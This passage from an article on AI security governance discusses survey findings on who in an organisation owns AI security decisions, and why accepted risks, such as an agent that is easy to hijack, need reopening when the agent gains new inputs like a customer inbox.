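An outsider can't easily tell these cases apart, but it helps to know whether anyone is responsible for the decision. In Zeltser's survey, the head of security was primarily accountable for AI security at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible. Organisations in this last group were about twice as likely as those where the head of security was accountable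 to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. The group is small, and organisations new to AI may lack both an owner and controls. Still, it is plausible, as Zeltser suggests, that many of them haven't made a deliberate decision.

Someone also has to reopen a decision when the facts behind it change. Because the agent reads only internal files, the software company might accept that its private model is easy to hijack. If a sales manager later connects the agent to the customer inbox, the company will run a risk that nobody agreed to.
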